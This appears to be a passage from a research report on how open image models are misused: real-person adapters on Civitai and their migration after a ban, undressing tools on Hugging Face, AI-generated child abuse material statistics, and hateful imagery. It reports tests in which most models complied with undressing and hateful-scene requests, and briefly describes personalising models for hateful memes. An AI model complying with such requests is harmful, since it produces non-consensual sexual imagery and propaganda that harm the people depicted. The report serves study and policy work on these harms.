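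Wagner and Cetinic attribute much of the site's development to its incentives. Users tip with Buzz and vote for the models that Civitai will feature in its generator, and both reward whatever draws attention. Wei and colleagues' figures partly support this. NSFW models earned nearly twice as much in tips as others, but the average was 70 Buzz, or seven cents. If incentives drove the change, popularity probably mattered more than tips. Neither study followed the same users over time, so neither can separate the effect of incentives from a change in who was using the site.

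### What people would pay for

Bounties give more direct evidence of demand, because requesters have to describe what is missing and offer money for it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from almost the whole period between the feature's launch and the end of January 2025. Requesters had awarded 84% of them by the time of collection. LoRAs were the most common request, with 2,984 bounties (62%), followed by finished images with 1,475.

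The team counted a bounty as NSFW if any of its example images was rated R or above, and 43% of bounties met this test. Some people asked for explicit content only in words, so the team used GPT-4.1 to check the text and images of the remaining bounties, which raised the share to 48%. GPT-4.1 agreed well with a human annotator who had labelled 150 bounties for comparison (0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect). OpenAI's moderation software, applied to the example images, flagged only 31% of the bounties that had images, mostly because it was more lenient about images that Civitai rated R.

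The NSFW share of new requests rose through the period and passed half by September 2024. NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and others $5.30, so someone with no technical skill could commission an adapter for a few dollars. Bounties totaled about $27,000 over more than a year, not counting private payments that some requesters mentioned in the comments.

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed by hand that 323 bounties, or 6.7%, asked for the likeness of a real person. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were NSFW by the team's test, so people rarely asked in public for sexual images of a real person. The other 299 are harder to interpret. A request that includes a clothed photograph of an actress and doesn't mention sex may come from a fan who wants portraits, but an adapter made in response will also work with an explicit model.

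In three cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this.

The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of bounties for real people, 53% of non-explicit bounties and 49% of NSFW ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally and 1 when one person posts everything, was 0.45, 0.41 and 0.37 respectively. Bounties for real people were somewhat more concentrated, but they did not come from just a handful of people. If Civitai had suspended the most active fifth of those requesters, 44% of the bounties for real people would have remained.

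The company's enforcement was uneven. Some bounties involving real people carried a notice that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use and told the person depicted how to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but on only 14 of the 24 NSFW ones (58%). Civitai prohibited all bounties involving real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of real people. Such requests were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2026.

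### After the download

Public records show fairly well what people uploaded, how they labelled it and what others wanted, but they show much less about how people used the models. A download may lead to thousands of pictures or to none, and people who generate pictures at home leave no trace on Civitai unless they post them. Wei and colleagues found only 11 posted images per real-person model, compared with 28 for other models. People may have used the real-person models less, but the lower figure may also reflect Civitai's ban on sexual pictures of real people, since anyone who made them had to keep them private or post them elsewhere. Because of that ban, the images posted on Civitai can't show how much NCII its models produce.

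Labels are also an imperfect guide to what a model does. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with NCII and CSAM returned over 29,000 models. The paper acknowledges that a single term does not establish a model's purpose. Several of the search terms are common in descriptions of lawful pictures.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tested whether models produce what their pages advertise. It counted 10,678 models on Civitai, as of May 2026, whose pages advertised something that at least one large hosting platform restricts. This very broad definition of harm includes lawful pornography and drawings of copyrighted characters. The researchers then generated pictures with 170 of the models they had found across eight platforms, and with 18 base models for comparison. Another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1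 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched what they advertised. The labels did predict the output, but the base models could already produce much of the requested content.

Wang and colleagues found 16 models of online content creators for which the maker stated on the model's page that the training pictures came from the person's own social media accounts. Most records do not show what happened to the person depicted. The least famous people are the most likely to be missing from the research, because Hawkins and colleagues left Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads out of their hand-labelled set, and the language models that Wagner and Cetinic used could not recognise someone without a public record. Both methods would miss a model of a private individual downloaded only by ten people who know her.

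## Civitai's ban on models of real people, and where the models went

In May 2025 Civitai stopped hosting models of real people, even those whose pages had followed its rules, and deleted at least 50,000. By July more than 5,000 of these were on Hugging Face, and people on an anonymous forum were sharing similar ones. Many copies were already on users' computers, so the ban is a useful test of what a hosting platform can achieve by removing files.

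### Pressure from payment processors

Civitai banned models of real people because payment processors objected to its content. The processors did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers and journalists had criticised the models since 2023, but Civitai kept them until the processors intervened. Early in May, Civitai told users that it would have to change its content policy. Later that month it announced the ban and promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted their models.

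The figure of 50,000 comes from a list of the deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic compiled. It is well above the roughly 34,000 models that carried Civitai's real-person flag in January. The site had kept growing, and some models of real people had probably never been flagged.

The new rule was easier to apply than the old one because moderators no longer had to judge a model by its example pictures. It was also much broader, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire.

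### Five thousand files on Hugging Face

Civitai's warning gave collectors time to make copies. Some users started organising an archive on Discord as soon as the company mentioned policy changes, and hundreds of people had joined by July. They moved the files to Hugging Face under uninformative names and kept an index elsewhere. A 404 Media reporter looked up entries from Wagner and Cetinic's list in that index and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models. That is roughly a tenth of the total, though both counts are minimums. Many of the rest presumably survive in private collections, since people had downloaded such models millions of times.

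It was debatable whether all these files broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues had described the policy as covering any content published without the consent of the people it represented. As 404 Media quotes it, the consent requirement applied to sexual content, and nothing expressly forbade a model of a real person. Such a model makes sexual images only if someone asks for them. The company had been stricter at least once. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down a model of Xi's singing voice, partly on the ground that the site's terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden, then US president, stayed up.

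Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of other files named as tools for making pornographic images of particular celebrities. One was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, sent Hugging Face the files' addresses, and by 24 July 2025 the company had removed some but not all of the models. It had not banned the few users who appeared to have uploaded much of the collection, and their accounts still held many similar models.

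Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for these models itself. It could have done so with fairly little work. Wagner and Cetinic's list gave each deleted model's SHA-256 hash, a long number computed from a file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, so a platform with the list could find unaltered re-uploads automatically. Reviewing a few prolific accounts would have taken even less work.

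When Transformer checked again a year later, the model of the actress was gone, as were some or all of the files in the accounts it had reported, though most of the accounts still existed. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) reports that many comparable adapters remained. One user hosted more than a dozen for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face had removed a fair number of the files that outsiders pointed out, but after a year it still hosted models whose file names showed that they broke its policy.

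### Did the sharing move to 4chan?

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) examined what people shared on discussion sites after the ban in *It Takes a Forum*. The researchers, led by Kevin Butler at the University of Florida, collected 282,154 comments from 4chan, where almost everyone posts anonymously, and 78,308 submissions from six sections of Reddit devoted to sexual AI content. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand and used software to label the rest. They did not view any images, so their results concern only what people wrote.

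On Reddit, 3,683 submissions named at least one of 54 commercial services that undress a person in a photograph. Two thirds of those submissions included a referral link, which typically earned the poster credits. 4chan users instead preferred to run models on their own computers. About 12% of the comments there mentioned a resource for making or sharing the images, most often a LoRA. Regulars reposted the same guides in each new thread, and the researchers used these guides to find 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities and none of men.

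Mentions of such resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, about two months after Civitai's ban. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign of "possible displacement", and the timing supports no stronger conclusion. They began collecting comments after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with the level before it. Their data also cover only 22 days of June, so even at a constant daily rate of mentions, July's total would have been about 40% higher than June's.

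The short month doesn't explain why mentions fell again after August. If people had moved permanently from Civitai to 4chan, mentions would probably have stayed at the higher level, unless most of them only needed to replace a collection once. The count also includes things that have little to do with Civitai, such as advice on hardware and mentions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

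Other causes are possible. *From Celebrities to Anyone* notes that MrDeepFakes, a prominent site for sexual deepfakes, closed on 4 May 2025, and its users may also have moved to other sites. Press coverage of the re-uploaded models in July may also have drawn people. Medeiros and colleagues themselves cite evidence that media coverage of an earlier undressing tool drew people to technical forums.

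Users' comments are better evidence than the timing. In July one commenter complained that, since Civitai had banned celebrity LoRAs, people had to make new ones privately, and that LoRAs of two women could not be found. This is only one comment, but it links the ban directly to sharing on 4chan and suggests that the ban had made some LoRAs scarce. The strongest evidence that files moved is still the list of re-uploads on Hugging Face, because a reporter matched individual models to individual deletions.

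### Private individuals

A ban on shared models mostly protects famous people, because they are the people strangers want models of. *From Celebrities to Anyone* studied a different section of 4chan from 27 January to 8 March 2026 to find out who appears in the finished images. Automatic detectors helped identify 15,902 sexual AI images and 8,203 videos. Of these 24,105 items, 55.8% depicted people whom the software did not recognise as celebrities, a category that included influencers with more than 10,000 followers. The paper puts the corresponding figure in earlier studies at 4.7%.

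Much of that difference comes from where the researchers looked. Earlier work studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while this part of 4chan had no such rule. The numbers also vary widely within 4chan. In the section that Medeiros and colleagues studied, software labelled 6,098 comments as requests involving celebrities and 190 as requests involving people the requester knew. In the later study, requests for non-celebrities were almost three times as common as requests for celebrities.

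The classifier labeled 88 of 100 test images correctly, and it would have counted an obscure actress or a person invented by an AI model as a non-celebrity. But more than 13,000 items fell into that group, so even with errors on this scale, thousands of the pictures and videos would still show private people.

Civitai's old catalogue would rarely have included a classmate or a neighbour, so it is of little use to people who make such pictures. Some train their own adapters. One 4chan user in the data of Medeiros and colleagues claimed to have followed a guide for making LoRAs of celebrities and made one of every girl the user knew. Others don't need an adapter, because newer models can edit or animate a single photograph.

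### Ready-made editing tools

Hugging Face offers many such models ready to use. Besides files for download, it hosts "Spaces", small web applications that let anyone run a model in a browser, often on Hugging Face's own machines. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). *Unmoderated by Design* examines only the risk to real people and does not object to AI pornography as such.

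They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, mostly the filter that came with the original Stable Diffusion, and none contained a check on prompts or uploaded pictures. This method could miss a filter inside an outside service that a Space calls, because it covers only the Space's own code.

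Missing filters would matter less if the models refused requests to undress people, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain request to undress her, and seven models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

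The auditors tested the models as hosted and trained nothing, so a user of these tools needs only a photograph and a web browser, and does not have to fine-tune a model or find an adapter. The auditors did not separate base models from derivatives, and someone else may have fine-tuned some of the seven before uploading them.

To see what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded the requests for a week. The Spaces returned an error message every time instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of them (about 790) as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, who was a woman in 95% of those cases. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests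 involved a recognisable person, which fits the finding from 4chan that private individuals are common targets.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this type, since openly sexual ones would attract more such requests. The true share could also be lower. They recorded nothing that would identify users, so they could not tell how many people made the requests, and someone who got an error message may have tried several wordings. People with an innocent task may also have gone to better-known tools, while people whom other services had refused were more likely to try an unfamiliar one. The auditors acknowledge that some uploaded pictures may have been AI-generated. Still, the experiment shows that a generic editing tool on Hugging Face can receive hundreds of such requests in a week.

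### Hugging Face's response

Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication. In statements to WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan repeated both statements in a letter to Hugging Face that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) released.

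Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote on 30 July and asked for answers by 20 August. She asked how Hugging Face reviewed a Space before the public could use it, how many Spaces it had identified as able to make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried platform-wide filtering, and what had prevented it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

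The company's technical argument has some merit. Unlike OpenAI, which runs its own generator, Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces with code by many authors. But it doesn't have to read every request to find the tools that produce these images. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated its page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether an application can generate NCII. It ran the prototype on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that could. A platform could run such a test when someone uploads a Space, and again when the author changes it. It would be harder to decide what to do with a general editing tool that fails the test but that most people use to remove backgrounds.

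On 3 September, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). NVIDIA promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. It said its engineers could help improve safety, among other things, but made no commitment on intimate images. Two months later, Hugging Face's enforcement still looked uneven, at least for another kind of model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left others up, without explaining why.

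### Whether removal only moves files

A sceptic of the ban can point out that volunteers restored thousands of models within about two months, that people can still make new adapters from ordinary photographs, and that much of the exchange has moved into private groups researchers cannot see. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier work in which closing one site simply moved sexual deepfakes to another. More than a year after the ban, Medeiros said in the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* that people were still posting such pictures on 4chan.

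This evidence shows that the files survived, but not how many people kept using them. Before the ban, visitors to Civitai could search for a celebrity by name. Afterwards, they had to know about the archive and its index, and have a computer and software that could run the file. A committed collector would manage that, but many casual visitors probably would not. None of the studies compares downloads of the same models before and after the ban, which would be the most direct measure of how many people gave up.

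Indirect evidence suggests that convenience matters a great deal. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate that people used Grok to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or over 270,000 a day. The section of 4chan in that study, where producers mostly used open models, yielded fewer than 600 a day. The comparison is rough because the Grok figure covers all the sexualised images it generated, including milder ones, while the 4chan figure covers only images posted there. Still, so large a gap is hard to explain unless Grok's lack of setup contributed to it.

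Medeiros and colleagues also found that people who cannot make the pictures themselves rarely get them from others. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image on 4chan (0.4%) received a reply with one. The true rate is probably higher because the labelling software missed many such replies, but most requesters seem not to have received an image.

Difficulty can also lead people to learn from others. Of the 71 named users who started posting images during the study, 40 (56.3%) had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions or files. (The university's news item misreports this percentage as a share of the teachers.) The study gives no matching figure for users who never started, so this does not prove that the teaching led them to start posting. But it gives platforms a reason to remove guides as well as models.

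Removing a reward can also reduce how often people mention a service. In October 2025, the undressing service that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms so that it could cancel the credits people earned by recruiting others. Mentions of it dropped sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to competing services.

On this evidence, Civitai's ban probably reduced casual use of celebrity models but did little to stop committed users. It did almost nothing to protect a private person whose acquaintance has her photograph and access to an editing tool. Hugging Face is better placed to help her than Civitai was, because people can use a model in a Space without having their own copy. If the company switches the Space off, they must find another service or learn to install the model on their own computers.

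## Models trained to produce child sexual abuse material

Civitai bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and people who fine-tune models to produce CSAM mostly exchange them elsewhere, often on dark web forums. Academics can't lawfully collect this material as they collected Civitai's models. Nearly all the public evidence therefore comes from a few organisations permitted to view it and from reports that technology companies file, and these two kinds of source measure different things.

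### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that helped Black Forest Labs clean its training data, employs analysts who assess suspected CSAM against UK law. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that in 2025 the analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic child sexual abuse. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which they recorded the child's sex.

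AI material is still a small part of what the charity handles. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page of the IWF's annual data, traces the 8,029 files to 491 reports. The charity dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 635 involved realistic AI imagery. One report can lead to many files, so a few large finds can change the yearly file count considerably.

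The number of still images fell as the number of videos rose. The IWF counted 15,036 AI files across 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. In 2025 there were about 4,600 stills, roughly a third fewer. IWF analysts believe some people switched to video when several open video generators came out that year. The charity cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

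bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Because the 2025 count was low, 2024 is a more cautious comparison. Analysts found these images at about 1.8 times the 2024 monthly rate.

### Models on offer

In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on offer on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports celebrities, while others produced particular kinds of abusive content. The IWF expects the true number to be much larger because people also exchange models privately, where its analysts cannot see them.

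Rebecca Portnoff, a data scientist who has worked at Thorn, an American organisation against child sexual abuse, gave Bloomberg a broader count. Portnoff said offenders were using more than 500 open models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Bloomberg published the figure in an October 2026 feature, which Tangermann (2026) summarised for the news site Futurism in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*.

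This agrees with the direction of the IWF's evidence, but the number depends on what counts as a model. If every adapter counts, three forums like the one the IWF examined would be enough to pass 500. If only base models and their main derivatives count, the same number would mean that offenders had taken up a large share of the open models available. Closer searching may also explain part of the rise.

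Portnoff's estimate in 2023 was more modest. O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press that Thorn had found AI-generated images to be a small but steadily growing share of the material abusers had. Portnoff also suggested then that companies could track abusive models by their hashes, as they already track abusive images, but this would catch only exact copies. A later section covers ways to detect previously unseen models.

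### Why a model harms a survivor again

The IWF uses the name "Olivia" for a woman now in her twenties. Someone she trusted sexually abused her from age three to eight, and the pictures he took have circulated widely ever since. In recent years the charity's analysts have found free, downloadable adapters trained on those pictures.

The photographs were already doing lasting harm because nobody can retrieve every copy. IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. The survey predates modern image generators, so it measures the effect of circulation alone.

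A model adds to this harm because it can generate an unlimited number of new images from a fixed set of photographs. Analysts have seen AI images of known victims that depict more severe abuse than any of the original images. Another survivor, whom the Guardian called Megan, feared that manipulated images would suggest that she had enjoyed the abuse or that it had not hurt her. Such images misrepresent what was done to her as well as invading her privacy.

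New images also weaken one of the few protections survivors have. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, keeps a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images, which companies use to find and remove copies. By the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The list is useful because the same pictures recur often. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. A newly generated picture of the same child is not on the list, and analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash.

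Realistic output also makes it harder to find children who need help. The IWF's analysts can often tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened. They lack that knowledge when the child is unfamiliar, so investigators may search for a child who doesn't exist, or mistake a real child in danger for an artificial one.

AI material harms real children when the model was trained on images of their abuse, as with Olivia, or when the pictures show identifiable children, even if they were never physically abused. In these cases, it is wrong to argue, as some people do, that the material is less harmful because no child was present. Some even argue that it could serve as a safe substitute for people attracted to children. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page reports more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and the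 offender was often someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

IWF finds no evidence for the substitution claim, which concerns how viewers behave. The charity cites *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) for the view that realistic synthetic images reinforce an existing sexual interest in children. It also cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who used CSAM on the dark web, of whom 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. The survey concerned CSAM in general, and respondents chose to take part. It can't show that the images caused the contact, since people already inclined to approach children may also view more of this material, but it doesn't support the idea that viewing is a harmless outlet.

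### What the 1.5 million American reports contain

US companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of these reports did not concern AI-generated images, so the 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 does not show that the output of such images grew at the same rate.

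Riana Pfefferkorn explains how the confusion arose in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company may tick it because a user generated an abusive image, entered a text prompt asking for one, or uploaded an old abuse image to an AI tool. It may also tick the box after finding old abuse images in data it planned to use for training.

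Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, all of this last kind. The company had compared its training data with hashes of known CSAM, and it told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It used a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the reports may therefore not have involved CSAM.

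NCMEC couldn't check Amazon's reports because they contained neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have the information needed to make the reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

By then the misreading had spread. In July 2025 the New York Times had described 485,000 reports from the first half of that year as evidence of a flood of AI-generated material, although 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Techdirt notes that the newspaper's correction a day later said the total included attempts to generate images as well as finished ones, but still did not account for the training data. In October 2026, Tangermann still described all 1.5 million reports as instances of AI-generated CSAM.

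On 31 March 2026 NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) published a breakdown:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, other reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool, with no written prompt | over 145,000 |
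| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | over 133,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports in the third row clearly concern finished AI images. NCMEC combines them with the next two groups of users to count more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. Four fifths of these concern someone who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Doing so is serious and may revictimise the child in the file, but the number doesn't measure how often the tool produced a new image.

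Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, nearly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. The true increase may be larger, because the 2024 total may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year. In January Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI CSAM were "very low-volume". NCMEC's later breakdown makes that hard to maintain for reports of attempts, though it remains fair for reports of finished images. Reports may also have risen faster than abuse, since companies find more when they check more.

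Companies also leave much AI material unlabeled. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 submitted images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000 that way. The same reporting system therefore greatly overstated the number of AI-related cases while understating the number of AI-generated files.

Neither number covers much of what people do with open models on their own computers. Companies filed over 99% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, and they can report only what passes through their services. NCMEC's data therefore can't show whether open or hosted models are used to produce more abuse material.

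### The discovery in LAION-5B

Amazon was checking for a problem that had already affected Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's first versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, compiled and published by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them.

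LAION took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection groups, including the IWF. Stability AI told the Associated Press that its own filters removed unsafe content before it reached the models (Fortune, 2023). These steps helped with future training but did not affect models already downloaded or other people's copies of the original list.

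The suspected images were fewer than one in a million of the entries, although the search could not have found every one. Such a small share probably does not explain why offenders could adapt Stable Diffusion to make CSAM, because a model can also combine elements of lawful pictures, as Black Forest Labs points out. But the proportion hardly matters for the children in the photographs, because a company had used records of their abuse to build a commercial product without anyone having checked for them.

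### The argument over open release

*Video Deepfake Abuse* compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered its training data and prompts, and required users to register. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on data containing a substantial amount of pornography and had an output filter that users could switch off. Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports no known evidence that anyone used it successfully at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became common tools for that purpose.

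Stella Biderman, who co-wrote this account, works at EleutherAI, a research group known for publishing open language models, and so has no general objection to open weights. For sexual images of real people, including children, the comparison clearly favours the closed model. But it does not isolate the effect of closing the weights, because OpenAI also filtered the data and controlled who could use the service. The paper therefore attributes the problem to a combination of poor data filtering, weak safeguards and open release.

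Evidence from offenders supports the case for closed models more directly. IWF analysts report that these offenders still prefer open models. The analysts have seen members of dark web communities warn each other against hosted services, and some forums ban people who try to use them, because a company could keep records and identify the user. A company hosting a model can also file a report. With a downloaded model there is, in Portnoff's words, "almost no way to have oversight".

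Defenders of openness can answer that hosting guarantees none of this. Elon Musk promised for years to stop people from making CSAM with his company's models, but Tangermann reports that people were still doing so in October 2026. The behaviour of cautious dark web users is also weak evidence about a teenager who uses a commercial undressing app on a classmate. These are good reasons not to trust every company that keeps its weights private, but the owner of a hosted model can still fix it, and a court can order the owner to do so.

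Another defence is that the damage is already done, because keeping the next model closed would not remove Stable Diffusion from the countless computers that already have it. That may be true of still images, but the argument is weaker for video. The IWF says that offenders adopted new open video generators as soon as they came out in 2025, when its count rose from 13 videos to 3,443. Each more capable release can give offenders new capabilities. The charity says open models are several months behind the best hosted ones and expects that gap to narrow.

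Earlier in 2023, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told the Associated Press that publishing the dataset would help keep a handful of companies from controlling AI, and that it would be "much safer and much more fair" if everyone could benefit (Fortune). This is a reason to accept some misuse in exchange for wider access, and the IWF itself grants that open technology supports legitimate research. Schuhmann's argument does not establish how much misuse is acceptable, however, and the people harmed by it, such as Olivia, have no say in that decision.

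*Video Deepfake Abuse* proposes that developers may publish weights but should first filter sexual material from the training data and build in safeguards that make misuse harder. Its reasoning, that extra effort deters casual users, matches what followed Civitai's ban. The paper searched Reddit for ten families of open video models. One family accounted for 40% of the results in sexual communities and 16% in ordinary ones, while another accounted for less than 1% in sexual communities and 11% in ordinary ones. These figures count search results for adult content of all kinds, not CSAM, and a model's popularity may reflect picture quality as much as safeguards. But they suggest that some open models are more attractive than others for making sexual material.

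Defenders of openness can also point to the LAION case, in which Stanford's researchers could find the abuse images because LAION had published its list. By contrast, Amazon found suspected CSAM in private data and said only that it came from external sources, so outsiders could not trace it. But a developer can open its data to inspectors without releasing a model's weights to everyone.

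## Extremist imagery: how much depends on custom models

Extremists seem much less wary of hosted generators than people who make CSAM are. Monitoring groups have documented thousands of AI-made propaganda pictures, and the tools they name are mostly commercial services such as DALL-E and Grok. Researchers showed in 2023 that a person could personalise an open model to produce hateful memes, but there is little public evidence that extremists often do so.

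### Personalising a model to a hateful meme

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), by Qu and colleagues, compared how often four image generators produced unsafe pictures, including sexual, violent and hateful ones. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.92% of its output. Hateful memes often spread as variants, in which a familiar caricature takes on the features of a politician or group that the poster wants to attack. The researchers then tried to produce such variants deliberately, using three editing methods that work with Stable Diffusion.

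One method was DreamBooth, with the meme as the subject and prompts that combined it with a person or a community. Textual Inversion learns a new word for the subject but leaves the network's weights unchanged. SDEdit requires no training. It partly covers an existing picture with noise and has the model redraw it to fit a prompt.

Of the DreamBooth pictures, 24% were hateful variants, showing features of both the original meme and the target. Qu and colleagues judged these comparable to variants collected from the real world. Their judgement covers only that 24%, but someone who can generate pictures at almost no cost can discard the rest. The experiment shows that personalisation works for this purpose with a model now several generations old, but not that extremists were using it.

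Nobody appears to have published a count of hate-symbol adapters on any hosting platform, including Civitai and Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic could count adapters of real people because Civitai flagged them, and sexual images because Civitai rated them, but the large studies of the site had no similar label for extremism. Newer work on adapters that hide their purpose has the same focus. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) lists copyrighted material, real people and NSFW concepts as things an uploader may fail to disclose.

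Custom models for extremist imagery would be difficult to count even with a label, because the same file could be used to make both extremist and ordinary pictures. An adapter for German uniforms of the Second World War could serve a war film, a board game or a neo-Nazi channel. The cartoon frog Pepe began as a harmless comic character, and many people still use him that way.

### What models draw without any special training

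*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a much newer study that Qu also co-wrote, tested only unmodified models. It examined an old propaganda device, the use of animals to stand for a human group. The researchers collected 792 images from 4chan's political board in March 2026 and kept the 35 that two reviewers independently accepted as clearly hateful scenes. They described each scene in words, replaced the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or a popular toy character, and gave the descriptions to eight image generators. They also asked models to make the same substitution in 30 hateful pictures from Wikimedia Commons.

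Across all tasks, 88.3% of the 14,250 planned requests produced a picture that human reviewers judged hateful. The table gives this percentage for each of the main models. Some developers supplied a different version of their model for each task.

| Model | Weights | New picture from text | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Open | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Open | 98.7% | 88.0% |
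| FLUX.2 [dev] | Open | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 | Closed | 98.7% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Closed | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT Image 2 | Closed | 66.6% | 68.0% |

Most of the closed models did no better than the open ones. The exception was OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which still drew two thirds of the scenes. It refused more often in English, producing a picture for 55.8% of the English descriptions and 77.3% of the Chinese ones. All of those pictures were hateful.

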